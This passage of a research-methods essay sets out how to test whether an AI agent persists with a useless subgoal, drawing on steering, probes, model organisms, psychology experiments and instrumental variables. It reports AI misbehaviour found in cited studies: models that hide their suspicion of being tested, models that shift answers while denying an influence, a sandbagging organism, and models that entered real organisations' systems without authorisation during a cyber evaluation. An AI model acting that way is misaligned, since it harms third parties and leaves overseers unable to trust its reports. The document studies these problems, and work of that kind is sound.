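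Okcu and colleagues found that editing the model's activations had little effect on its actions. They edited activations from the last 12 tokens of its reasoning, from which a classifier could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as a random change of the same size. Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended move, and replacing all of them produced it in 20.8 percent of cases. Adding a single sentence to the reasoning had been far more effective.

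They point out that these failures don't prove the model ignored the information, since other edits might have worked. The classifier also measured how decided the model was rather than which move it preferred, so an edit at the same place could easily fail to change the move.

Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering intervention sometimes pushed a model's answers in opposite directions at different points in a conversation. Before steering the credits agent, the experimenter should therefore test the edit on agents that have learned from job times that credits work and have no apparent reason to collect them except to save time. Steering these agents towards "credits are useless" late in a run should make them stop collecting credits, and a random edit of the same size should not.

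If it passes that test, the experimenter can apply it to copies of the agent that kept collecting credits after the update. The experimenter can also ask the steered copies how long the next job will take with and without a credit.

- If the copies stop collecting and their two estimates become equal, a remaining belief in credits was probably sustaining the behaviour.
- If the estimates become equal but the copies keep collecting, the edit reached a belief that affects their estimates but was not what kept them collecting. Habit, an instruction or intrinsic value could explain why they continue.
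- If neither changes, the edit may not have worked in this context, and the experimenter learns little about the agent.

The copies might also stop because the edit damaged their ability to work, so the experimenter should check that they still run jobs normally and remember the deadline.

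## Checking whether the agent thinks it is being tested

An agent that suspects a test may think that the update message is made up and that credits still work. This suspicion affects its credence that credits help. Alternatively, it may accept that credits have stopped working but think that somebody is grading its reaction. That can leave its credence unchanged but change what it expects to gain by collecting a credit.

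Each suspicion can make the agent stop or continue.

| What the agent suspects | Why it might stop | Why it might continue |
|---|---|---|
| The message is invented | It plays along with the scene | It thinks credits still save time, or that no real jobs are at stake |
| The message is true, but someone is grading the reaction | It thinks graders want it to give up credits | It thinks graders want it to stick to its first instructions |

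Suppose an agent is certain that credits are useless but still values each one as much as two steps of job time. It would normally spend one step to get a credit. If it expects graders to penalise each useless credit by the equivalent of 1.5 steps, a credit is worth only half a step to it, so it stops. We can therefore keep the earlier conclusion, that an agent which stops values a credit at no more than one step, only if the agent expects no such penalty. If the agent instead expects graders to reward useless credits, it can keep collecting them for that reward and appear to value them intrinsically.

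An agent's doubt that the scene is real can also make a very small value look larger than it is. Suppose the agent values a credit at a fifth of a step of real work, so it wouldn't normally give up a step to collect one. If it thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the jobs are real, it values a step at only a tenth of the usual amount. That is less than the value of the credit, so it gives up the step.

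### People in experiments

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that reveal to a subject what an experiment is meant to show. He thought most subjects want to be good subjects, and that they work out the experiment's purpose and act to support it, often without realising.

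Orne was looking for a task that people would soon abandon. Each subject received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, and an instruction to keep working until the experimenter came back. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, subjects finished a sheet and then picked up a card with instructions to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. Every card was the same, but subjects typically kept going for several hours. They said afterwards that they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar.

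Anyone who recorded only these people's behaviour might have concluded that they liked adding. The participants could see that the sums were useless, but they thought doing them served some other purpose. Each group had only three or four people, and Orne called the work highly informal.

A persistence test also has demand characteristics, which are cues to what the experimenter expects. Orne remarks that when an experimenter gives the same test before and after a treatment, even the dullest student realises that something is supposed to change. A message about credits between two stretches of identical work is a similar cue. Orne also suspected that subtle cues have the strongest effect, because subjects who recognise what the experimenter expects may change their responses in the opposite direction to be honest. Language models can also respond to such cues, as gpt-oss-120B did when Bose's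 prompt named Asch's conformity experiment.

Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology* describes a control from Orne's hypnosis research in which some people only pretended to be hypnotised. They received the same cues as the real subjects, so if both groups behaved alike, the cues alone could explain the result. In the credits example, a fresh copy that has never collected a credit could read a description of the task and the message, then act as it thinks an agent in this test would. If fresh copies collect as many useless credits as the real agents do, the behaviour need not come from a value the real agents acquired over thirty steps. As Orne acknowledged, a match between the groups doesn't show that the real subjects used the cues.

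### Did Milgram's participants believe in the shocks?

A persistence test is valid only if the agent believes the update message. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments depended on belief in the same way. A scientist told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, and the other person was working for Milgram. Many participants continued to the highest level, and textbooks usually conclude that ordinary people will hurt someone if an authority tells them to. That conclusion follows only if the participants believed the shocks were real.

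*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) uses an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, to compare participants who fully believed they were causing pain with those who did not. Those who fully believed it gave lower shocks on average in 18 of 23 variations of the experiment. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the data came from 656 questionnaires that participants completed after the experiments. Of these participants, 56 percent had refused at some point to continue, and those who believed the other person was in pain were two and a half times more likely to refuse.

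Niemi, Machery and Doris reanalysed Milgram's data and report in Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* that participants instead overwhelmingly said they had believed in the shocks, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people who knew the shocks were fake would have become so visibly distressed.

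Both analyses depend on what participants said afterwards. Someone who had given the highest shock had an obvious motive to say he never thought the shocks were real. Orne describes why subjects might instead hide their suspicions, in what he calls a "pact of ignorance". Subjects know that seeing through an experiment may spoil their results, and experimenters don't want to lose the data, so neither pursues the question. Nobody can go back and ask Milgram's participants what they believed just before they pressed the switch, but an experimenter can ask a forked copy of an agent what it believes just before it acts.

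### What agents say without being asked

The simplest way to check whether an agent suspects a test is to read its reasoning for remarks about tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares this with two other methods. The researchers used four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and produced the tools' output, and the surrounding software closely imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

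A language model scanned the transcripts for any mention of a test, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 percent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 percent with reasoning. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

These figures include passing remarks. Models often mentioned that they might be in a test, did the task anyway, and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. A remark therefore doesn't show that the model still suspected a test when it made its choice, or that the suspicion influenced the choice.

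An agent that never mentions being tested may still suspect it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison from one of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. The UK institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 percent of evaluations when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But the rate at which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the newer model less suspicious.

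System cards typically measure evaluation awareness by counting a model's remarks about being tested, so a falling rate may mean only that the model has stopped mentioning its suspicions. Experimenters can create the same problem by discarding runs. In the UK study, the model playing the user could go back and try a different approach when the tested model refused or mentioned a test, and the final conversations mentioned tests less often. If experimenters rerun the credits task until the agent says nothing about tests, the agents in the runs they keep may be just as suspicious as those in the runs they discard.

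An agent may also mention a possible influence but wrongly deny that it has any effect. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad cause. Claude models often revised their estimates until they reached the good side, while insisting that they were ignoring the bet. In one example, the good cause would benefit from an estimate below 40 million, and Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million.

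Betley and colleagues detected the good cause's influence on the estimates by switching which side of the threshold helped it and comparing the results. They note that recent Claude model cards describe the models as mostly faithful and honest, with exceptions that involve awareness of graders and evaluations. If the credits agent writes "this may be a test, but I'll do what I would normally do", the experimenter should compare its choices in runs that look more and less like tests.

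### Questions and transcript comparisons

In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed that leading models could tell evaluation transcripts from real use much better than chance. Souly and colleagues used that study's prompts to question a model after a run. They loaded the whole transcript into the model's context and asked whether the interaction had been an evaluation. In a second method, they showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation.

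For examples of real use, they took transcripts of their own institute's work with Claude Code. They then summarised the tasks in those transcripts and reran them in their simulation, to compare real and simulated versions of the same kind of work. Shown the two side by side, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated version, and the best, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62 percent of the time. But models readily distinguished the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because those scenarios were unusually sensitive.

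Souly and colleagues conclude that their software had removed most of the suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, but not the suspicion caused by an unusual task. Some of the suspicion about the task may be harmless, since a model would also be suspicious if given the same task in real use.

The credits example has the second problem. Even with realistic tools, it is odd for a scheduler to reward credits for thirty steps and then send a message saying they do nothing. To measure how much suspicion the message adds, the experimenter could ask models to compare real scheduler logs with simulated runs, first without the message and then with it. If the message makes the simulation much easier to recognise, a more ordinary change might help, such as a cache that becomes useless when the data moves to a faster disk.

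These methods measure whether a model can recognise an evaluation, not whether it did so during the run. A model that knows one of two transcripts is an evaluation will look for clues that an agent busy with a task might ignore. Asking the model directly has the same weakness, even when the experimenter asks a copy of the agent forked just before the choice.

### Suspicion the agent does not mention

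Researchers could use probes for evaluation awareness to detect suspicion without asking the agent about it. They usually train these probes on pairs of prompts, for example one stating that the model is talking to a real user and another stating that it is talking to an evaluator. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish evaluation from deployment in every model tested, with an AUC above 70 percent. But when the models answered prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark, more than 93.9 percent of the responses contained no sign that the model recognised a test. A model can represent the difference between two kinds of text without concluding that someone is testing it, so these results don't show that the models were suspicious without saying so.

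To check such probes, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to build a model that would reveal this by training Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model not to mention the symbol or evaluations in its reasoning, so the symbol served as a label for awareness of being tested that the model did not state.

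The researchers tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. They used ten probes, 22 readings from the Jacobian lens, and "activation oracles", which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. They built all of these from the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. None predicted it reliably.

The label also has weaknesses, particularly for agents. When the system prompt identified the model as one of the fictional family, the symbol appeared in 99.7 percent of answers on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, but almost never in the two agentic benchmarks. Even when the prompt also announced an evaluation, the symbol appeared in only 6.3 percent of runs on one of these and 0.4 percent on the other. The model may have used the symbol mostly when it recognised the format of a quiz question, which is different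 from suspecting that somebody invented a message in the middle of a long job. The probes' failure is therefore a reason to distrust them, but it doesn't show how well they would detect suspicion in the credits agent.

### Steering away from suspicion

An experimenter can also try to reduce the agent's suspicion by steering its activations towards those of a model in ordinary use. Hua and colleagues tested this on a model they had trained to write type hints, a kind of Python annotation, only during evaluations. Steering made the model write fewer type hints, even when the prompt still contained a cue that it was being evaluated. This result was easy to interpret because they knew in advance how the model's behaviour should differ between the two settings. A result with the credits agent would be harder to interpret, because the experimenter doesn't know what the agent would do if it thought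 it was unobserved.

The steering might also change the behaviour directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied this using harmful requests, which models refuse more often when they say they may be in a test. They identified the neurons (single values inside a layer) whose activity differed most between sentences where a model mentioned a test and the other sentences in its reasoning, then fixed each neuron at its average value in those other sentences. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test from between 12.6 and 51.8 percent, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4 percent.

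QwQ-32B, the model the researchers studied most closely, also refused less often. The drop in remarks about being tested could not fully explain this, because refusals also fell on questions where the model had not originally mentioned a test. On those questions, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons fixed lowered it to 54.5 percent.

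Earlier work had identified a direction in models' activations that promotes refusal. Feng and colleagues repeated that work's intervention but preserved each layer's original output along that direction. They compared the two versions to divide the fall in refusals into three parts.

- The direct effect on the refusal direction accounted for 48 to 57 percent.
- Responses that would otherwise have mentioned a test accounted for 4 to 10 percent, and the margin of error included zero.
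- The remaining 39 to 47 percent came from responses with no such mention. Unspoken awareness may explain some of this, but so may other internal changes.

About half of the fall therefore happened because the intervention weakened refusal itself. Someone who saw only that the model mentioned tests less and refused less could easily have attributed the whole fall to reduced suspicion. The breakdown comes from one model and one set of questions, but the same mistake is possible with credits. If steered agents collect more credits, they may be less suspicious, or the edit may have made them less careful about wasting steps. The experimenter should apply the same edit to agents that face another useless but harmless action, such as reopening a file they have already read. If they do that more often too, reduced suspicion is a less convincing explanation for the extra credits.

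### When the simulation was real

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes cases in which models had the opposite problem and mistook real events for part of a test. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, models got into real organisations' systems without authorisation. These runs involved three models, which differed in what they came to believe.

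- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised, in all four of its runs, that it had reached a real system. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four because the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, and wrote that its plan would then be unacceptable. It talked itself out of this, partly because it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof of staging. It never reconsidered, and interpreted later signs of real activity as scripted.
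- An internal research model treated what it found as simulated for most of its run. It then concluded from new evidence that the target was real, and stopped.

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both carried on, but Mythos 5 thought it was in a simulation, while Opus 4.7 had recognised that the system was real. An observer who saw only their actions could not have told which model held which belief. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It says the models that continued after recognising a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its account describes that reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs. Anthropic also warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

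Mythos 5 is the most useful case for a persistence test. It started from a false statement in its prompt and explained away the evidence against that statement. An agent convinced that its task is staged could also explain away a true update message, and even the job times that confirm the message.

### What matters about the suspicion

Asking the agent "Is this a test?" doesn't reveal whether it believes the message. Let q be the probability it gives to being in a test, p₁ its credence that credits still help if it is in one, and p₂ its credence that they still help if it is not. Its overall credence is then

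p = q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₂.

Two agents could both be 90 percent sure they are in a test and both set p₂ at 0.05, but differ in p₁. The first thinks test designers usually make their simulated schedulers do what the notices say, so its p₁ is 0.02 and its p is about 0.02. The second thinks designers often invent notices, so its p₁ is 0.5 and its p is about 0.46. If neither values credits or cares about graders, the first stops and the second continues, although both would give the same answer if asked whether they are being tested.

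The experimenter can learn more by varying the agent's suspicion and seeing what else changes. They could prepare two versions of the run, identical except that one contains hints of a test, such as a folder called "eval_scenarios". Forked copies of the agent then estimate how long the next job will take with and without a credit, while the original agents choose whether to collect one. Other copies answer the question about being in a test, to check that the hints worked. The table gives invented results for three models, each of which becomes much more suspicious when it sees the hints. All three estimate 7 steps for a job with a credit.

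| Model | Estimated steps without a credit, plain version and version with hints | Agents that collect, plain version and version with hints | Likely effect of the suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 and 7 | 70% and 30% | Changes the choice but not the belief |
| B | 7 and 10 | 10% and 65% | Makes agents doubt the message |
| C | 7 and 7 | 60% and 60% | None that the test can detect |

Model A's agents seem to collect fewer credits when they think they are being observed, so the version with hints understates how strongly intrinsic value or habit drives them to collect. Model B's agents mostly continue because they doubt the message. Suspicion poorly explains why model C's agents continue, unless they were already so suspicious in the plain version that the hints didn't change their choices.

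Results like model C's are quite possible. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. They also cite Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that the effect of steering test awareness on behaviour varied in size and direction between models. An experimenter therefore can't correct for suspicion with a standard adjustment and has to measure its effect in the model being tested.

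The experimenter can also tell the agent that it is in a test, that the scheduler's notices are accurate, and that nobody will score it on the credits it collects. An agent that believes this has no reason to doubt the notices or to perform for graders. The assurances about the notices and about scoring should go to separate groups of agents, so that the experimenter can see which one changes their choices. If agents collect more credits after learning that credits don't affect their score, they had probably been holding back.

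The assurances work only if the agent trusts them. Orne found that psychologists' use of deception was so well known among students that they often distrusted even honest experimenters. Language models may also learn about this deception from their training data. That is another reason to make the update message true, and a reason to say that it was true when publishing the test.

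## Combining the checks into a verdict

The experimenter has now questioned copies of the credits agent, given them other tasks, probed the original and looked for suspicion. Each result is evidence about what the agent believed when it chose whether to collect another credit. When the results disagree, how they disagree often suggests which experiment to run next.

### Patterns and next steps

In the table, "high" means that the probe gives a high probability that credits still help.

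| What copies say about credits | Their plans and estimates | Probe | Suspects a test | Keeps collecting | Reading | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They help | Include credits | High | No | Yes | Missed or rejected the message | Show the agent two timed jobs |
| Useless | Include credits | High | No | Yes | Repeats the message without using it | Add a status summary before each choice |
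| Useless | Leave credits out | High | No | Yes | Has the information but may not use it when choosing, or the probe is wrong | Try the probe on facts that haven't changed |
| Useless | Leave credits out | Low | No | Yes | Believes the message; collects from intrinsic value, habit or an instruction | Have it run a job for another agent; vary the stakes |
| Useless | Leave credits out | Low | Yes | Yes | As above, or expects graders to reward credits | Tell it that nobody scores credits |
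| Useless | Include credits | High | Yes | Yes | Thinks the message is invented and plays along | Let it see that the scheduler's notices are accurate |
| Useless | Leave credits out | Low | Yes | No | Believes the message, but may be holding back for graders | Tell it that nobody scores credits |
| Useless | Leave credits out | Low | No | No | Believes the message and values a credit at one step or less | Cut the price to a tenth of a step |
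| They help | Include credits | High | No | No | Obeys the message as if it were an order | Add that collecting credits is still allowed |

Only the fourth row comes close to showing intrinsic value, and it still leaves habit and instructions to rule out.

When a copy's answers conflict with its plans, the plans usually deserve more weight, because the copy can't produce them by repeating the message. A conflict between the plans and the probe is harder to resolve. The probe reads the original agent just before its choice, while the plans come from copies with a different task, so both results may be right.

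Agreement between checks is weaker evidence when the checks share a flaw. Questions and planning tasks both make a copy think about the scheduler, which the original may not have done. Schulz and Scheuber recommend testing each rival explanation with its own indicator, as clinical neuropsychologists do. A low score on a memory test could come from poor memory or from deliberately doing badly, so neuropsychologists add a recognition test with two options per question. It is hard to score far below chance on that test without knowing the answers. Similarly, an experimenter can't infer from the extra credits alone that the agent disbelieved the message, because the disbelief is supposed to explain those credits.

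### Why not drop the runs that fail the belief check?

Discarding every run in which the agent didn't believe the message can spoil an experiment on persistence. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain why. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the treatment. If the researcher selects subjects by something the treatment may have changed, the remaining groups can differ in ways nobody measured. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 46.7 percent had selected subjects by such a variable or controlled for one.

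An experiment about a Colorado judge demonstrated the problem. About 1,200 people read her biography and said how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. For half of them, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. But among people who afterwards placed her within one point of themselves on a seven-point ideological scale, it seemed to raise support by 0.257 points. The added sentence had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who placed her close to themselves after reading it were more conservative than those who did so without reading it.

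The same reversal can happen with credits. Suppose 100 agents receive the update message and 100 receive an irrelevant notice. Belief checks find that 70 agents in the first group and 10 in the second accept that credits are useless. (A few agents might infer this from the job times without the message.) Afterward, 42 agents in the first group and 90 in the second keep collecting credits. The table shows one set of agents that would produce these figures.

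| When the agent accepts that credits are useless | Agents in 100 | Keep collecting after the irrelevant notice | Keep collecting after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without the message | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only with the message | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| Never | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 42 |

If the experimenter drops every agent that failed the belief check, 70 agents remain in the message group, and 12 of them (17 percent) keep collecting. Ten remain in the other group, and none of them keep collecting. The message then appears to raise persistence by 17 percentage points, when it actually lowered it by 48.

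The 17 percent figure accurately describes those 70 runs, but the experimenter can't extend it to the other 30. Agents that have come to want credits may be slower to accept bad news about them. If half of all agents want credits, and 40 percent of these accept the message compared with 80 percent of the others, then only a third of the agents that accept it want credits. If agents that want credits were instead more likely to accept the message, the share would be above half.

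Montgomery and colleagues advise researchers to measure attention before random assignment. An experimenter can't measure whether an agent believes a message before it arrives, but can see how the agent handles an earlier one. For example, the experimenter could send a notice at step 15 that the log folder has moved. If the experimenter keeps only the runs in which the agent uses the new folder, and then randomly assigns the update message, the groups stay comparable. But an agent that believes a notice about a folder may still doubt one about credits.

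### Using the message as an instrument

Another solution, from economics, keeps every run by using an instrument, which is something that shifts a supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, describes an experiment by McDonald, Hiu and Tierney on whether flu vaccination prevents hospital visits. They sent letters encouraging vaccination to randomly chosen doctors, rather than assigning patients to be vaccinated, and the letters served as the instrument. In the credits example, the instrument is the message, and the supposed cause is the agent's belief in it.

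The estimated effect of belief on persistence is

effect = (change in persistence) / (change in acceptance) = (0.42 − 0.90) / (0.70 − 0.10) = −0.48 / 0.60 = −0.80.

The division works because the message does not change the belief of 40 in every 100 agents. If the message affects behaviour only through belief, these agents behave the same way in both groups. The whole fall of 48 must then come from the 60 agents whose belief the message changed, and 48 is 80 percent of 60.

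Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (*Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, 1996) call such subjects compliers and show that, under certain assumptions, the ratio is the average effect among them. Imbens and Angrist (1994) had named this quantity the local average treatment effect. It is local because it excludes agents whose belief stayed the same, including the 30 that never accept the message.

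Of the 42 agents in 100 that kept collecting after the message, 20 to 30 didn't believe it, and 12 to 22 persisted despite believing it. Only ten agents in 100 stopped after the irrelevant notice, so at least 20 of the 30 that never accept the message must be agents that keep collecting, and they do the same when they receive the message. This means the 42 percent figure overstates how many agents value credits for their own sake. Even some of the 12 to 22 may have acted from habit or followed an instruction.

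The method also works well with forked copies, because an evaluator can measure the change in acceptance using only the copies and the change in persistence using only the original runs.

### How the assumptions can fail

The experimenter can easily assign messages at random by forking each run at step 30 and sending the copies different ones. It is much harder to ensure that the message works only by changing the agent's belief. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) stress in *Lecture Notes 5* that random assignment doesn't guarantee this.

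The assumption fails when an agent takes the message as an order to stop. Suppose 12 of the 30 agents that never accept the message stop collecting out of obedience. They account for 12 of the 48 agents that stopped because of the message, so belief stopped only 36 of the 60 compliers, and its true effect is −0.60. If all 48 had stopped out of obedience, belief would have had no effect, and the formula would still give −0.80. Jones (2015) argues in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* that in some common applications the assumption is likely to fail among subjects whose status the instrument doesn't change, which here are the agents that never accept the message.

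The experimenter can test for obedience by sending a third group an order that leaves out the information, such as "please collect no credits for now". If many of these agents stop collecting even though their copies still estimate that credits save time, agents in this task readily obey such messages, and the update may have worked partly as an order.

Another test uses a second instrument that contains no instruction, such as the pair of timed jobs. Suppose seeing those jobs raises acceptance from 10 to 85 percent and lowers persistence from 90 to 45 percent. The estimate is then −0.45/0.75 = −0.60. The gap between −0.60 and −0.80 could come from agents obeying the message, but the jobs may also have convinced a different set of agents.

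The method also assumes that the message never makes an agent less likely to accept that credits are useless, though it might have that effect on a suspicious agent. Suppose the message convinces 70 agents in 100 but makes ten others abandon a correct belief they already held. Belief lowers persistence by 70 percentage points in the larger group and by 10 in the smaller one. The number of agents who persist then falls by 49 in the larger group and rises by one in the smaller, a net fall of 48, while the number who accept that credits are useless rises by 60. The formula gives −48/60 = −0.80, which is larger than the true effect in either group.

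The experimenter can send the message to 20 copies of one agent run and the irrelevant notice to 20 more. If acceptance is clearly lower among the copies that received the message, the assumption has failed for that run. This test isn't possible with people, because nobody can see how the same person would have reacted without the message.

Finally, the formula treats belief as either present or absent. An agent's credence that credits help might fall from 60 to 30 percent, which could change its behaviour without counting as acceptance. Setting the threshold at the break-even credence, 20 percent in this example, reduces the problem for agents that weigh drawbacks and benefits sensibly.

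### What errors in the belief check do

The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the belief check. Let h be the share of accepting agents that the check recognises, and f the share of other agents that it wrongly counts as accepting. If these rates are the same in both groups,

measured change in acceptance = (h − f) × true change.

Suppose the check correctly counts 74 percent of accepting agents and wrongly counts 10 percent of the others, so h − f is 0.64. The 10 percent measured in the group with the irrelevant notice are then all false positives, and the measured change of 60 points corresponds to a true change of 0.60/0.64, or about 94 points. The effect of belief is −0.48/0.94, or about −0.51.

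The error may instead depend on whether an agent received the message, because only agents that received it can pass a weak belief check by repeating it. If ten of the 70 agents that seemed to accept the message were just repeating it, the true change is 50 points and the effect is −0.96.

| Belief check | True acceptance without and with the message | Effect of belief | Agents in 100 that believed the message and kept collecting |
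|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 10% and 70% | −0.80 | 12 to 22 |
| Misses 26% of accepting agents and wrongly counts 10% of the others | 0% and 94% | −0.51 | 36 to 42 |
| Counts ten agents that only repeat the message | 10% and 60% | −0.96 | 2 to 12 |

All three rows fit the same measured percentages, so an experimenter who doesn't know the check's error rates can't tell which row is correct. In the second row, most of the agents that persisted believed the message, and something other than doubt kept them going. In the third, at least 30 of the 42 didn't believe it. An estimate below −1 would at least signal a problem, because belief can't lower persistence by more than 100 percentage points.

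### Trying the checks on agents with known beliefs

The best way to learn the checks' error rates is to run them on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known belief or goal. A full trial would need four agents.

| Agent | Expected behaviour after the update | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Believes credits are useless and doesn't value them | Stops | Little or no intrinsic value |
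| Believes credits are useless and values them | Continues | Intrinsic value |
| Thinks credits still work and doesn't value them | Continues | Message not believed, value unknown |
| Thinks credits still work and values them | Continues | Message not believed, value unknown |

The experimenter could instil the beliefs with invented documents about the scheduler, and could instil the value by rewarding an agent for collecting credits in many tasks where credits have no use. A separate task with no jobs would show whether the agent gives up anything else it wants in order to get credits. Someone who doesn't know which agent is which would then apply all the checks and give a verdict on each run.

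Even fairly accurate checks may mislead if agents rarely value their subgoals intrinsically. Suppose the checks give a positive result in 80 percent of the runs where the agent does and in 10 percent of the runs where it doesn't. If only 5 percent of agents in ordinary experiments value their subgoals intrinsically, about 30 percent of the positive results will be correct.

Nobody seems to have built these four agents, but Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested belief measurements in a similar way at the UK's AI Security Institute. They first examined seven families of model organisms already used to test lie detectors, and found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might just say it automatically.

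Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new organisms with seven hidden behaviours, using two 27-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One organism believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. They kept only the runs in which a model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested some organisms on tasks unlike those in training. For example, a model that thinks the user is a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine "je suis allée". The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60 percent of such tasks with the older Qwen and 78 percent with the newer one.

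Cooney and colleagues scored each lie detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing scores 0.50. When a prompt told models to lie, the two probes and a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the new organisms, these medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had given it an advantage by selecting runs in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

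The invented check that misses 26 percent of accepting agents also has a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and its errors were enough to change the verdict on the credits agents. At a balanced accuracy of 0.65, h − f is only 0.30, so a check could never measure a change in acceptance of more than 30 points, even if the message convinced every agent. These scores are for detecting lies, so an experimenter would have to measure the rates for beliefs about credits separately.

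Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' set, and most of the results were much better. The main exception was the model trained to do badly on maths problems in English, which may not have believed it had that goal. The probe's AUC rose from 63 to 93 percent once the model's context included an example of the hidden behaviour. Yet the maths organisms had done best in Cooney and colleagues' verification, reasoning about underperforming on 94 percent of unfamiliar maths questions. A model organism may therefore have its known belief in one context and lack it in another, so the experimenter has to verify the belief in the setting where the checks will run.

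Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge a circularity. To show that an organism has a hidden belief, researchers must detect the belief, so they can only build organisms whose beliefs some method can detect. The checks may do worse on beliefs that no method has found.

A more basic objection is that a goal deliberately trained into a model may differ from one that arises by itself. Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to produce examples of each hidden behaviour, then trained models on those examples without the prompt. They warn that the trained models probably still resemble models following a prompt, and that lying which emerges at another stage of training could look quite different inside the model. The objection applies strongly to persistence tests, which are meant to detect a value that grew out of thirty steps of useful collecting.

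Training an agent through rewards alone, with no text describing a love of credits, would bring the organism closer to the real case. Such organisms are rare. In an audit of 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states, Schulz and Scheuber found only two in which a language model's state arose without any description of it in the input. As a control for trained states, they propose showing an untrained copy the training examples or a description of the training. If that copy behaves like the trained one, we can't tell the effect of training from the effect of reading about it.

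Success on the four organisms would therefore show that the checks can work, but not how often they err on values that arise naturally. Failure would be more conclusive, because checks that miss a deliberately planted value are unlikely to find a subtler one.

### A protocol

Before the main runs, the experimenter should measure the checks' error rates on the four organisms and write down which verdict each pattern of results will lead to. The remaining steps could go in this order.

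1. Make the change real. At step 30, credits stop saving time in every run, whatever the agent hears about it. Check that no instruction still asks for credits and that they serve no other part of the task.
2. Fork each run at that point and randomly assign the copies to the update message, an irrelevant notice, an order without a reason, or a pair of timed jobs. Vary who sends the message and how many steps credits used to save.
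3. Just before the agent's next choice, fork again. Ask the new copies what has changed since the task began, then how long the next job will take with and without a credit, and discard them.
4. Give other copies a schedule to write and job times to estimate for a second agent. Count vague answers separately.
5. Apply the probe to the original run at the same moment, including to facts that haven't changed. If it gets those wrong, leave it out of the verdict.
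6. Repeat some runs with hints of a test, and others with an assurance that nobody is scoring credits. See whether either one changes the copies' job estimates or only the collecting.
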